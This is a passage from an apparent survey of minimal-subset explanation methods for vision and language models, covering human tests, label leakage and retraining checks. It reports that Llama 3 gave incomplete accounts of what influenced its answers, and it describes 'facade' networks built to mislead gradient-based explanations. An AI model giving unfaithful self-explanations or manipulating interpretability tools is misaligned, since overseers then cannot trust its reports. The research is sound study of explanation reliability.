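Other recent search methods work with ordinary vision models but don't provide this kind of proof. DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues, requires only that the model's top label stay the same. It uses no gradients, and it sets internal signals to zero instead of replacing pixels.

Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight signals, of which only 2 and 4 are needed. Removing signals 1 to 4 changes the label, but removing 5 to 8 does not, so the search removes those four together. It can't remove either half of the remaining set, so it tries single signals and removes 1. It then tries larger groups again, returns to single signals and removes 3. Signals 2 and 4 remain. Removing either changes the label, so the result is single-feature minimal, though Khadka and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be a smallest set.

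For networks in which each signal contributes separately to the final scores, they test each signal only once and say that the guarantee still holds. This isn't always true. Suppose the chosen label's lead over its only rival is −3 plus the contributions of three signals, worth +2, −3 and +5, so the lead starts at 1. Removing the first signal would lower the lead to −1, so that signal stays. Removing the second raises the lead to 4, so that signal goes. Removing the third would then lower the lead to −1, so that signal stays. But a second round would find that the first signal can now be removed too, leaving a lead of 2.

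To draw a heatmap, DD-CAM weights each remaining signal by how far the label's score falls without it. When Khadka and colleagues used these heatmaps to mask ImageNet photographs, the confidence of two vision transformers fell by an average of 8%, compared with a fall of 14% for the best of seven similar methods. The search took 1.5 to 2 seconds per image.

The regions DD-CAM highlights look compact and usually lie on the object. They look compact partly because the method enlarges a coarse grid of internal signals into a smooth map, which can't show scattered pixels. A test on 1,000 chest X-rays compared the maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. On average, DD-CAM's maps covered 69% of the box, but only 31% of the highlighted area lay inside it. The figures for the best similar method were 57% and 25%.

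### Optimizing a mask

SEAMS, by Trędowicz and colleagues, does use gradients, but to adjust a whole mask at once instead of ranking pixels for removal. The user chooses an output g to hold constant. It can be the probability of a label, the network's summary of the whole image, or its representations of the separate patches. The method then minimizes

average of ‖g(altered masked image) − g(original image)‖² + λα.

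The first term penalizes changes in the chosen output, averaged over random shifts, rotations and colour changes. In the second, α limits how much of the image may stay visible, and λ sets how heavily visible area is penalized. Keeping one pixel visible leaves less room for others, so most mask values end up close to 0 or 1.

How much of the input the method keeps depends on what it preserves. On ten images with a small vision transformer, the average budget was 1.7% when the method preserved the label's probability, which averaged 0.93 with a blurred copy filling the rest of the image. The average budget was 8.6% for preserving the image summary and 6.3% for preserving the patch representations, but the patch representations' cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.69, where 1 means the same direction. The optimizer can therefore fail to hold its target constant, so the result needs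 checking.

The regions usually look meaningful. Masks for a label's probability pick out distinctive parts of an object, while masks for the image summary cover more of it. In pictures with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask often keeps only one or a few, because these are enough. To check that the method wasn't just tracing edges, Trędowicz and colleagues repeated it on 100 images after randomizing the network's weights. The overlap between the new and original masks was only 4% of their combined area, so the regions depend on what the network has learned.

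SEAMS doesn't guarantee minimality in any of the three senses. Its optimizer can settle on a mask that is larger than necessary, and λ balances size against accuracy without setting a minimum confidence. More computation doesn't always help. The top-ranked 10% of pixels gave the original label an average probability of 79.6% after 50 steps (5 seconds per image) and 73.1% after 500 steps (49 seconds). Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs produce sparser masks, which rank fewer of the pixels in that 10%.

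### Choosing a search

| Search | Suitable inputs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | Sentences and images of about 1,000 pixels | No single feature can go |
| Greedy gradient search | Photographs and long texts | The set is sufficient with the chosen replacement |
| Mask optimization | Photographs, when connected regions are useful | Nothing until the final mask passes a separate test |
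| Verification | Small networks or additive models | The label holds for every value in the range |

For a sentence of up to about 15 words, exact leave-one-out takes so little compute that there is no reason to estimate the scores. Testing every combination of words is also feasible, since it takes at most 32,768 runs, and unlike leave-one-out it is sure to find a smallest set.

For a photograph, the gradient search followed by rounds of single-pixel removal gives the same single-feature guarantee as the exact search. Mask optimization is better if the set should keep the confidence high even when the image shifts slightly. Its mask values are fractions, so the user should choose a definite set of pixels from them, fill in the others and measure the confidence again.

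Verification is worth the effort when a wrong assurance could do harm and the network is small enough to verify. The user has to choose ε to match the changes that could occur, because a proof for changes of 0.01 doesn't cover what the network does when the other pixels are removed.

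## Testing whether people can use what remains

A researcher who calls "did" or a scatter of 24 pixels meaningless has already seen the full input. A better judge is someone who sees only the reduced input and has to answer the same question as the model. This test needs controls because almost any input is harder to classify when most of it is missing.

### Designing the test

People's scores on reduced inputs mean little without scores on full inputs for comparison. Different groups should see the full and reduced inputs, since someone who has read the full question may remember it when shown the fragment. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes another approach for images, which expresses each person's score on masked images relative to their score on intact ones to account for differences in skill.

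Another group should see inputs cut to the same length by removing words at random. If this group does equally well, the words the search kept are no more useful to people than random ones. Testing several levels of reduction shows when people can no longer answer, but each person should see a given input at only one level.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, adds a "cannot tell" option. Without it, people who have no idea must guess, and some of their guesses will be right. He also mixes in unaltered images to identify participants who are not paying attention.

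Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) used several of these controls in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* Their model, LimitedInk, learns to select a fixed share of a text's words and to classify the text from those words alone. They showed 110 crowd workers between 10% and 50% of the words from film reviews, chosen either by the model or at random. The reviews were drawn from a set of 100 that the model had classified correctly. No worker saw the same review twice, and gaps of random length hid how much text was missing.

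When workers saw 10% of a review's words, they guessed its sentiment correctly 61% of the time if the model had selected the words and 63% if the words were random. Blind guessing between positive and negative would be right 50% of the time. The model's selection helped when workers saw more words. With 40% of the words, they recognized 76% of the negative reviews from the model's selection and 63% from random words. For positive reviews, the figures were 85% and 79%.

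These results count against a common reason for seeking the smallest sufficient set, which is that smaller subsets are easier to interpret. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls this a "widely held belief". Shen and colleagues tested only one dataset and one way of choosing words, so the 40% level is not a general rule. But a method that always returns the shortest sufficient text may return far less text than a reader needs to benefit from its choice of words.

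### Questions and captions with most words missing

Feng and colleagues tested people on their three tasks, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the original text and another saw the reduced text. The model gives the same answers for both versions, so any fall in the human score widens the difference between human and model accuracy.

| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text | Preferred to random reduction |
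|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

SQuAD answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the right one. People's scores fell by 49 points on SQuAD and by about as much on entailment pairs. On neutral pairs they fell by less than three points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. "Neutral" is also a natural answer when a fragment contains too little information to judge. The small drop is therefore poor evidence that the neutral fragments kept their meaning.

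The SNLI results don't fully support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. If the workers had learned nothing from the text and had picked each label with some fixed probability, their accuracies for the three labels would add up to 100%, whatever those probabilities were. The accuracies add up to 141% with the reduced hypotheses and 208% with the full ones, so people kept a little under two fifths of their advantage over guessing. This fits examples such as the reduced hypothesis "blue", which still contradicts a premise about a black shirt.

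For SQuAD and VQA, the accuracy people could reach by guessing is unknown. A paragraph may contain only a few plausible answers, and people could guess what someone might ask about a picture of a single yellow flower. Testing a group that saw only the paragraph or picture, without a question, would have provided this baseline.

The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison. Workers saw the original text with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred. The column gives the percentage of times they chose the one from input reduction, so 50% means it looked no better to them than random deletion.

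Feng and colleagues describe the result as almost fifty-fifty. For 200 independent choices, chance alone would usually give between 43% and 57%. The SQuAD figure lies within that range, though it rose to 62.75% after they retrained the model to be less certain about fragments. The VQA figure lies above the range, so people preferred the reduced questions about pictures to random words more often than chance would explain. The entailment figure is just below the range, so random words may even have looked slightly better.

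People might split evenly between the two versions because both are nonsense, because both are equally clear, or because the search does better on some examples and worse on others. A preference also doesn't show whether someone could answer the question, so measuring accuracy on the random versions, as Shen and colleagues did, would have been more informative.

### Photographs with most pixels missing

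In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten from each class. A network had classified every photograph correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers saw only the 5%, 30% or 50% of each photograph's pixels that survived backward selection longest.

| Pixels shown | Human accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
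| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 40.0% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 68.2% | 3.6 points |

Guessing would give 10%, so the volunteers got some information from even the sparsest images. Carter and colleagues suggest that it was colour, since blue sky points to an airplane, a ship or a bird. This could account for the whole result. Suppose people could tell from colour only whether a photograph belonged to those three classes or to the other seven. By guessing within each group, they would get a third of the 30 photographs in the first right and a seventh of the 70 in the second, which makes 20 out of 100.

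The study has several weaknesses. Four people are too few to say much about how viewers differ. They had no examples of masked images to practise on, and they never classified the full photographs. Carter and colleagues took their figure of about 94% for full images from Andrej Karpathy's 2011 account of classifying CIFAR-10 by hand. Nobody saw randomly chosen pixels either, so we can't tell the effect of having few pixels from the effect of having these particular ones.

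Every volunteer also saw the same 100 photographs three times, with more pixels each time. The smaller sets of pixels came first because the larger sets contain them, so starting with 50% would have revealed the answers. But the volunteers were least practised when they saw the 5% images, and by the time they reached the 50% images they had seen parts of each photograph twice. Both effects would make accuracy appear to rise more steeply with the number of pixels than it really does. Showing each level to different people would avoid the problem.

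A later experiment suggests that the order may matter little. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) also showed people increasingly complete pictures of the same objects. Ten new people who saw only the most complete of the fragmented pictures did no better or worse than those who had worked through all the levels. With so few new people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Everyone in the study had also practised on 24 other pictures first.

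These weaknesses are unlikely to overturn the main finding. Practice would have to raise human accuracy from 19% to over 90% to match the networks on the same share of the pixels. The test also gave people an advantage, because even the sparsest images they saw contained about twice as many pixels as the average sufficient subset.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent human studies mostly approach the question from other directions, and do not give people the minimal subsets of current models.

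Borji alters pixels instead of removing them, making a large, visible change to an image while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10 the network stayed 100% accurate, with confidence close to 1, even when the picture had turned into coloured noise. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognized 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. When Borji instead added random noise of the same overall size, the second network recognized only about 15%.

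Random noise did more damage than the method, so without a random control, one might wrongly conclude that the method was especially good at making images unrecognizable. The evidence about people comes from a pilot with only five participants. It supported the gap between people and the network but was too small to compare the method's damage with that of random noise.

*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) reversed input reduction by looking for the smallest crop of a video from which people, rather than a model, could still reliably name the action. The study cut 36 kitchen videos, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, into smaller and smaller crops and tested them on more than 3,000 people. Human accuracy dropped sharply when the smallest recognisable crop was reduced by one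 more step. The accuracy of a video model, Side4Video, declined gradually, and the model sometimes became more confident as the picture shrank. People depended on a few details, such as a hand touching an object, whereas the model relied more on the surroundings.

Human accuracy drops sharply partly because of how the experimenters chose the crops. They picked each crop because people recognized it but could not recognize smaller parts of it, so human accuracy had to fall at the next step, but the model's accuracy did not have to. Input reduction has the opposite bias because it picks the point where the model is about to fail and then tests people. The finding about which details people and the model rely on is more informative than the shapes of their accuracy curves.

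Lonnqvist and colleagues tested 50 people in a laboratory on outlines of everyday objects, broken into fragments. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people chose among 12 kinds of object. They were right half the time when shown 35% of the fragments, compared with 8% for guessing. Most of the more than 1,000 vision models tested scored barely above chance, although GPT-4o came close to the human level.

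People also did better when the fragments were short lines that followed the outline than when they were dots. They may therefore recognize a picture from a small remainder that preserves the direction of its outline, but not from an equally small scatter of points. Backward selection over single pixels does nothing to preserve outlines.

### Reduced inputs that make sense

Some very small subsets do make sense. In 2019, Carter and colleagues applied the SIS method to networks that predict whether a particular protein, called a transcription factor, will bind to a stretch of DNA 101 bases long. They used 422 datasets, with a separate network for each. Biologists have recorded many binding patterns, or motifs, in a database called JASPAR. A motif gives the probability of each of the four bases, A, C, G and T, at each position.

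To compare a subset with a motif, they lined the two up and calculated

divergence = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ(j) · log(Rᵢ(j) / Mᵢ(j)).

Mᵢ(j) is the motif's probability for base j at position i, or 1/4 if the position is outside the motif. Rᵢ(j) is 1 for a base that the subset keeps and 1/4 for every base at a masked position. The table shows what one position adds to the total, using natural logarithms and an invented motif.

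| Position | Base kept | Base masked |
|---|---|---|
| The motif gives A a probability of 0.91 and each other base 0.03, and the sequence has A | 0.09 | 1.27 |
| Outside the motif | 1.39 | 0 |

A subset therefore has low divergence only if it keeps the bases that the motif specifies and leaves out the rest. Across the 422 datasets, SIS subsets had significantly lower divergence than subsets from every rival method, including integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. SIS does not require the bases in a subset to be adjacent, yet the subsets for one protein formed two groups of short sequences that matched different parts of its known motif. The comparison ranks the methods but does not measure how often a subset captured the whole motif. Because the database is independent of the networks, the comparison is still stronger evidence than a researcher's impression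 that a subset looks sensible.

For handwritten digits, the subsets, which were often pen strokes, also helped to explain errors. Carter and colleagues made small, deliberate changes to an image of a 9 until the network confidently classified it as a 4. It was not clear from looking at the altered image what had changed, but its sufficient subsets contained strokes like those in the subsets for real 4s. When the network misclassified images of a 5 as a 6 or a 0, the subsets showed which part of the digit had led to the error.

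The beer reviews are the closest parallel to Feng and colleagues' text experiments. Sufficient subsets for the aroma rating had a median length of 3.9% of the review. Those for positive ratings included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful", and those for negative ratings included "awful" and "skunky taste". Most readers could guess the rating from these subsets, even though they are smaller shares of the input than the 5% of pixels that baffled the volunteers. One reason may be that a single word, unlike a single pixel, can express an opinion.

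A sensible word isn't always the right kind of evidence. A convolutional network predicted a good aroma from the word "delicious" alone, although the word normally describes taste. A person would probably guess the same rating, so this would count as a success in a test of human accuracy. Carter and colleagues found that another network, an LSTM, relied more on combinations of words about aroma.

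The researchers judged the digits and reviews by looking at them and did not ask independent participants to classify the subsets. The examples show that sensible subsets exist, but not how often people could use them.

### When people choose the sentences

One can also reverse the test by letting people choose what to keep and checking whether the model keeps its decision. Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in 994 of the beer reviews. Carter and colleagues kept the marked sentences, masked everything else, and measured the change in the predicted rating:

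f(marked sentences) − f(full review).

A value near zero means that the model gives about the same rating from the marked sentences alone. In one review, the prediction of 0.900 changed by only 0.003. In another, the prediction fell from 0.928 to about 0.624, well below the threshold of 0.85 for a strongly positive rating. The marked part of that review praised a balanced blend of honey, hazelnut and toast, which a reader would take as a favourable description of the aroma.

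Carter and colleagues report that results varied widely and that the sentences people marked were often not enough to preserve the model's decision. When they were, the model's own sufficient subsets were more likely to lie inside those sentences, though the correlation was only moderate (0.49).

They take the failures as a sign that the model bases many decisions on parts of the text that people would not choose, and suggest overfitting as a possible cause in the second review. That is plausible, since a reviewer's general enthusiasm can help predict an aroma rating without describing the aroma. But the annotators were looking for sentences about aroma, not for enough text to reproduce a rating. Masking most of a review also gives the model unfamiliar input, which could lower the predicted rating by itself. Replacing the unmarked sentences with ordinary neutral ones would help separate these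 causes.

### Unreadable to people, or empty of evidence

An input carries evidence for a label if that label is more common among inputs with the same features than among inputs in general. But whether an untrained person can name the label also depends on what that person knows. Most people would see the DNA subsets as meaningless strings of letters and could only guess whether a protein binds to them, yet the letters match a pattern that biologists had already established. Some of the beer subsets also require special knowledge. "Budweiser rice" predicted a poor aroma, which may make sense only to someone who knows that brewers use rice in some mass-market lagers.

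Low human scores on reduced photographs therefore support the claim that the networks use something people don't recognize. They can't show that the remaining pixels contain no useful information, and new networks can learn to classify images from the same 5% of pixels.

Practice could narrow the gap by improving people's performance. Lonnqvist and colleagues used 120 labelled examples of fragmented objects at each level to fit a new final layer to their vision models, an advantage that Carter and colleagues' volunteers never had. The models then did substantially better, although the rest of each network was unchanged. The networks had already been extracting useful information from the fragments, but their original final layers could not turn it into the right labels.

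The same may be true of people looking at scattered pixels. To test this, researchers could have one group practise on reduced photographs, with the correct label shown after each answer, and another practise on photographs reduced to randomly chosen pixels. Both groups would then classify new photographs reduced in the way they had practised. If the first group improved more, the selected pixels would contain evidence that people can learn to use. If neither improved, the evidence might still be there, in differences of colour or position too fine for people to notice or remember.

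## Telling a pattern in the data from a product of the search

People might learn to read scattered pixels with practice, and researchers have already trained networks on such pixels. But a new network could learn to name an object from the pixels that remain even if they carry no real evidence of it. The search used the first network's answer to pick those pixels, so the choice itself can reveal that answer.

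### New networks trained on the remaining pixels

In their study of overinterpretation, Carter and colleagues tested whether the tiny subsets reflected real signals in the dataset or only overconfident networks. They reduced both the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10 to 5% of their pixels, trained new networks on the reduced training photographs, and measured their accuracy on the reduced test photographs. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random 5% of the pixels.

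| Network | Whole photographs | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. A quirk in the first network's weights should not help a network that starts from different weights, yet the new networks lost almost no accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the benchmark. On this view, the problem lies partly in the dataset, because training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using such signals.

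They repeated the experiment on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels. In the next table, top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right label is the model's most probable, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five most probable.

| Pixels | Inception v3, top-1 | Inception v3, top-5 | ResNet50, top-1 | ResNet50, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.21% | 93.53% | 76.13% | 92.86% |
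| Selected 10% | 71.37% | 83.73% | 65.71% | 80.45% |
| Random 10% | 64.53% | 85.36% | 55.70% | 79.06% |

For Inception v3 on ImageNet, selected pixels give 71.37% top-1 accuracy and random pixels give 64.53%, so selection adds less than seven points. It also lowers top-5 accuracy by almost two points. A random tenth of a 299 by 299 photograph is about 8,940 pixels, spread evenly over the scene and about as many as in a complete 95 by 95 picture. The ImageNet result therefore shows mainly that large photographs contain much redundant information. The case for a hidden pattern depends on CIFAR-10, where selection adds about 44 points for ResNet18.

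### How a choice of pixels can reveal the label

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs and classifies 95% of test photographs correctly. A poorly designed search keeps the top half of a photograph if the network's answer was "cat" and the bottom half if it was "dog", and fills the rest with grey. The halves it keeps may show only wallpaper or grass.

A new network trained on these pictures only needs to answer "cat" whenever the grey is at the bottom. It will also be right about 95 times in 100, as long as the same search has reduced the test photographs. It will repeat the first network's mistakes, because a dog that the first network labelled a cat will have grey at the bottom. If the search had always kept the top half, the new network could have used only the wallpaper, and it would have been right half the time.

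This is label leakage, in which the positions of the kept features reveal the label, whatever their values. (The feature leakage that Shah and colleagues described is a different problem, about where gradients are large.) Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that real selection methods can leak in the same way. They examined methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks the features and a predictor that predicts the label from them. On handwritten digits, one such method, L2X, kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time.

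A single pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector sees the whole image, so it can recognize the digit and encode it by choosing a different pixel for each one. To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. Because the hiding was unrelated to the digit, this network couldn't learn a code. Given the pixels that L2X had chosen, it was right only 11.4% of the time. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under the same test.

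Training can lead L2X to develop a code because it rewards any choice that helps the predictor. Backward selection has no such reward, but leakage can happen without one. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) applied ordinary gradient-based heatmaps to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on only the positions of the highest-scoring pixels, without their colours. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one heatmap method, compared with 85% for a network given the whole photographs.

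They also explain when the positions of the hidden pixels will affect a retraining test. Let C be the label, M the mask that records which pixels are hidden, and x′ the reduced image after filling. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side limits how well a new network can do. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third, which is subtracted, is what the mask would add once the reduced image is known. If the filling is easy to recognize, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information. Rong and colleagues filled the gaps with the dataset average, and a small network could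 tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error.

A general definition comes from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let v be the positions that a method keeps and a the values it finds there. The choice encodes the label if, for some of the selections it makes,

P(label | values a at v, and the method chose v) ≠ P(label | values a at v).

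In one example, the input is three fair coin flips. With probability 0.9, the label copies the first coin if the third shows 1, or the second coin if the third shows 0. A method reveals only the coin that the third one selects and hides the other two.

Someone who sees the first coin and knows that the method chose it can predict the label correctly 90% of the time. If the method always showed the first coin, they would be right 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 70% of the time. The other 20 points come from the choice, which reveals the state of the hidden third coin. Puli and colleagues prove that this selection gets the best possible score on the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, so a good score from retraining can't rule out encoding.

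They found the same thing in the explanations of a language model, Llama 3. Each review had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives in place or told the reader to swap them. They asked the model for every word that had influenced its choice. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

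### Signs of leakage in the CIFAR-10 experiment

As a precaution against leakage, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the first network's predicted label instead of the true label. The selection therefore could not correct the network's mistakes, but it could still reveal the prediction. Identifying one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits of information, and the arrangement of 51 pixels among 1,024 positions could carry nearly 290. The zeros that replaced the other pixels are also easy to recognize. Whether leakage occurred can only be inferred, but the study's other results allow some checks.

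If the new networks get the first network's answer from which pixels were selected, their accuracy should depend much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network was trained on them. Carter and colleagues tested every combination of the two.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
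| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

The accuracies within each row are nearly equal. ResNet20's accuracy rose from 92.52% on whole photographs to 94.88% on a twentieth of the pixels when ResNet18 had chosen them. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.17% to 92.53% when it was given pixels that ResNet20 had chosen. Hiding pixels can't add evidence about the object, so ResNet20's extra two points must come from ResNet18's choice. The positions of the chosen pixels may have revealed the answer, or ResNet18 may have picked out useful values that ResNet20 would have overlooked. Either way, the accuracy doesn't measure what the pixels would show if no network had selected them.

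Carter and colleagues interpret the same table as evidence that the subsets contain no features specific to one network. Another of their results suggests that this interpretation needs qualifying. They gave the subsets from one ResNet18 to networks already trained on whole photographs. A second ResNet18 was right 25.8% of the time, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. They explain that the dataset contains many patterns and each network relies on different ones. Leakage would also explain the result, because a network that had never seen reduced photographs could not have learned how the choice of pixels reveals the label. The low figures could also come from the networks' unfamiliarity with masked images in general, so they don't show which explanation is right.

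Carter and colleagues also compared what the new networks had learned by testing them on whole photographs. They had trained some of the networks with random shifts and mirror images of the training pictures, and others without.

| Network | Selected 5%, no shifts | Random 5%, no shifts | Selected 5%, with shifts | Random 5%, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 21.0% | 38.7% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
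| ResNet18 | 20.9% | 26.1% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| VGG16 | 41.6% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 27.6% |

Carter and colleagues point out that whole photographs are unfamiliar to all these networks. But the networks trained on random pixels did better on them in five of the six comparisons, although they had been far less accurate on their own reduced images. With shifts, the networks trained on selected pixels were close to the 10% that guessing would give. One would expect this if much of what they had learned existed only in the selection.

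The ImageNet figures contain a similar hint. When Inception v3's first guess was wrong, the right label was among its next four guesses 59% of the time if it was trained on random pixels, and 43% if it was trained on selected pixels. Pixels selected to support one label would help a network guess that label but reveal little about the alternatives.

Leakage through exact pixel positions is unlikely to explain all of ResNet18's accuracy on the selected subsets. Shifting and mirroring would disrupt a code that depended on whether the pixels were on the left or the right, but they lowered accuracy only from 94.96% to 94.51%. However, a code could consist of shapes or particular combinations of colours, which would survive these changes. Random pixels already allow about 50% accuracy, so some of the evidence is certainly real, but it is unknown how much of the remaining 44 points comes from real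 evidence.

### The same experiment with models of code

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, extended the idea to models that find code matching a description, summarize code or detect duplicate bug reports. They masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the text, or reduced it to sufficient input subsets, and trained the models on what was left. They report that performance stayed within about 10% of its level with the full data, and conclude that the models overinterpret.

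| Model and measure | Full text | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, search for Python code | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| DeepCS, right code ranked first | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| DeepCS, right code in the top ten | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| CODE-NN, quality of summaries (METEOR) | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The results are more mixed than the summary suggests. CodeBERT lost little, but DeepCS lost 12 points on one measure, and CODE-NN's summaries lost seven points, about 40% of their original score. The tables list the masking rate under pre-training, the stage before a model learns its task. A model can tolerate heavy masking at that stage and still need the full text when it is used, so a high score after such training doesn't show that a fifth of a query is enough.

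The sufficient subsets are more direct evidence on this question. In one example, the query "Read a text file line by line" shrank to "red" and "lin". Li and colleagues say that nobody could find the right code from these fragments. But the letters come from "read" and "line", the two words Li and colleagues consider most important. The fragments may preserve the useful part of the query and look odd because the search could delete single letters. Retraining on such subsets raises the same worry about leakage as it does for photographs. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen letters would show whether the selection matters.

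### Confident subsets for labels chosen at random

If a search can find pixels that a model confidently assigns to a label unrelated to the picture, then finding such pixels is not evidence that the picture supports the label. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) tested this in an appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They drew four ImageNet photographs and five labels at random (gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier). For each of the 20 combinations, the gradient search found a set of pixels on which a vision transformer gave the random label a confidence above 90%.

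The number of possible subsets partly explains how this can happen. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 24 pixels from a small CIFAR-10 photograph, and an ImageNet photograph offers far more. At each step, the search hides the pixels that contribute least to the network's confidence in "shovel", so the remaining pixels are the ones that push the network most strongly towards that answer. Chefer and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input to produce a wrong answer.

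Their result shows that when a network confidently assigns a label to a subset of a photograph's pixels, it doesn't follow that the photograph contains evidence for that label or that the network used those pixels when it classified the whole photograph. If anything, the result strengthens the claim that networks can be very confident about pixels that mean nothing to people, since a network that is 90% sure of a shovel in a photograph without one is plainly mistaken.

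Twenty combinations are enough to show that such subsets exist, but too few to show how common they are. The test also departs from the original SIS method, which applies only if confidence in the label reaches the threshold on the full input. A search for the predicted label starts above 90% confidence and has to preserve it, while a search for "shovel" usually starts near zero and has to raise confidence by removing evidence for the other labels.

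The sizes of the subsets might therefore still be informative. Chefer and colleagues show the subsets but don't give their sizes. If a predicted label typically needed 5% of the pixels and a random label 30%, a small subset would be evidence about the picture. If both needed about 5%, the small size would mainly reflect the power of the search.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Reduced inputs are also unlike anything in the model's training data. Accuracy may fall on masked images because they are unfamiliar rather than because information was lost, and Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to deal with this problem. Jethani and colleagues write that there is no expectation about what a model will return on such inputs. Networks trained on whole photographs did little or no better than guessing on the random subsets of Carter and colleagues, while networks trained on such subsets were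 right more than half the time. A network's failure on a masked image therefore does not prove that the evidence is missing. Its success is also hard to interpret, because the network was never trained on mostly blank pictures.

Carter and colleagues stress that their subsets consist of unmodified pixels from real images, whereas adversarial examples add something artificial. But each picture as a whole is still artificial, since 95% of it is a uniform colour. A better argument is that equally blank pictures with randomly chosen pixels leave a network close to guessing, while the selected subsets bring ResNet18 back to about 95% accuracy. The selection must therefore supply something that random pixels do not. That could be evidence about the object, or a match with the peculiar way this network responds to mostly blank pictures.

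Retraining makes masked inputs familiar to the network but allows leakage. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes this trade-off and recommends training a single network on randomly masked inputs, then using it to evaluate every selection. Masked inputs are still familiar, but the network is never trained on the selections, so it can't learn their code. This test exposed the leakage in L2X. However, Puli and colleagues prove that it can still score a selection that encodes the label higher than one that doesn't. In the example with three coins, it would score the leaking choice higher than one that always revealed the third coin, which by itself carries no information about the label.

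A less conspicuous filling also helps. Rong and colleagues replaced each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those beside, above and below it and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. They solved the equations for all the hidden pixels together and added a little random noise. They then ranked eight heatmap methods by how quickly accuracy fell as they removed the top pixels, with and without retraining. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 with a constant filling and 0.84 with the new one, so retraining made much less difference to the ranking.

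This filling reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed the heatmaps before the test. Smoothing can't add information about the model, yet it lowered the average accuracy in most comparisons, so the test remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. The averaging has another drawback when only 5% of the pixels remain, because it spreads their colours over the whole picture and may make the scene easier to recognize.

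### Gradients altered to mislead the search

A search that ranks features with gradients has a further weakness, because a model's developer can change the gradients while leaving its answers almost the same. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, and added its output to that of an ordinary BERT model:

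combined(y | x) = original(y | x) + facade(y | x).

The facade gives every label about the same score, so it hardly affects the prediction. But it is also trained to have large gradients on stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). A function can have steep slopes even when its value barely changes. For example, 0.001 · sin(10,000t) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Adding the models' outputs also adds their gradients, and the facade's gradients dominate the sum.

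The combined model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of sentences in a sentiment task and 98% in SNLI. Wang and colleagues then ran input reduction on both models, shortening the premise in SNLI and the question in SQuAD.

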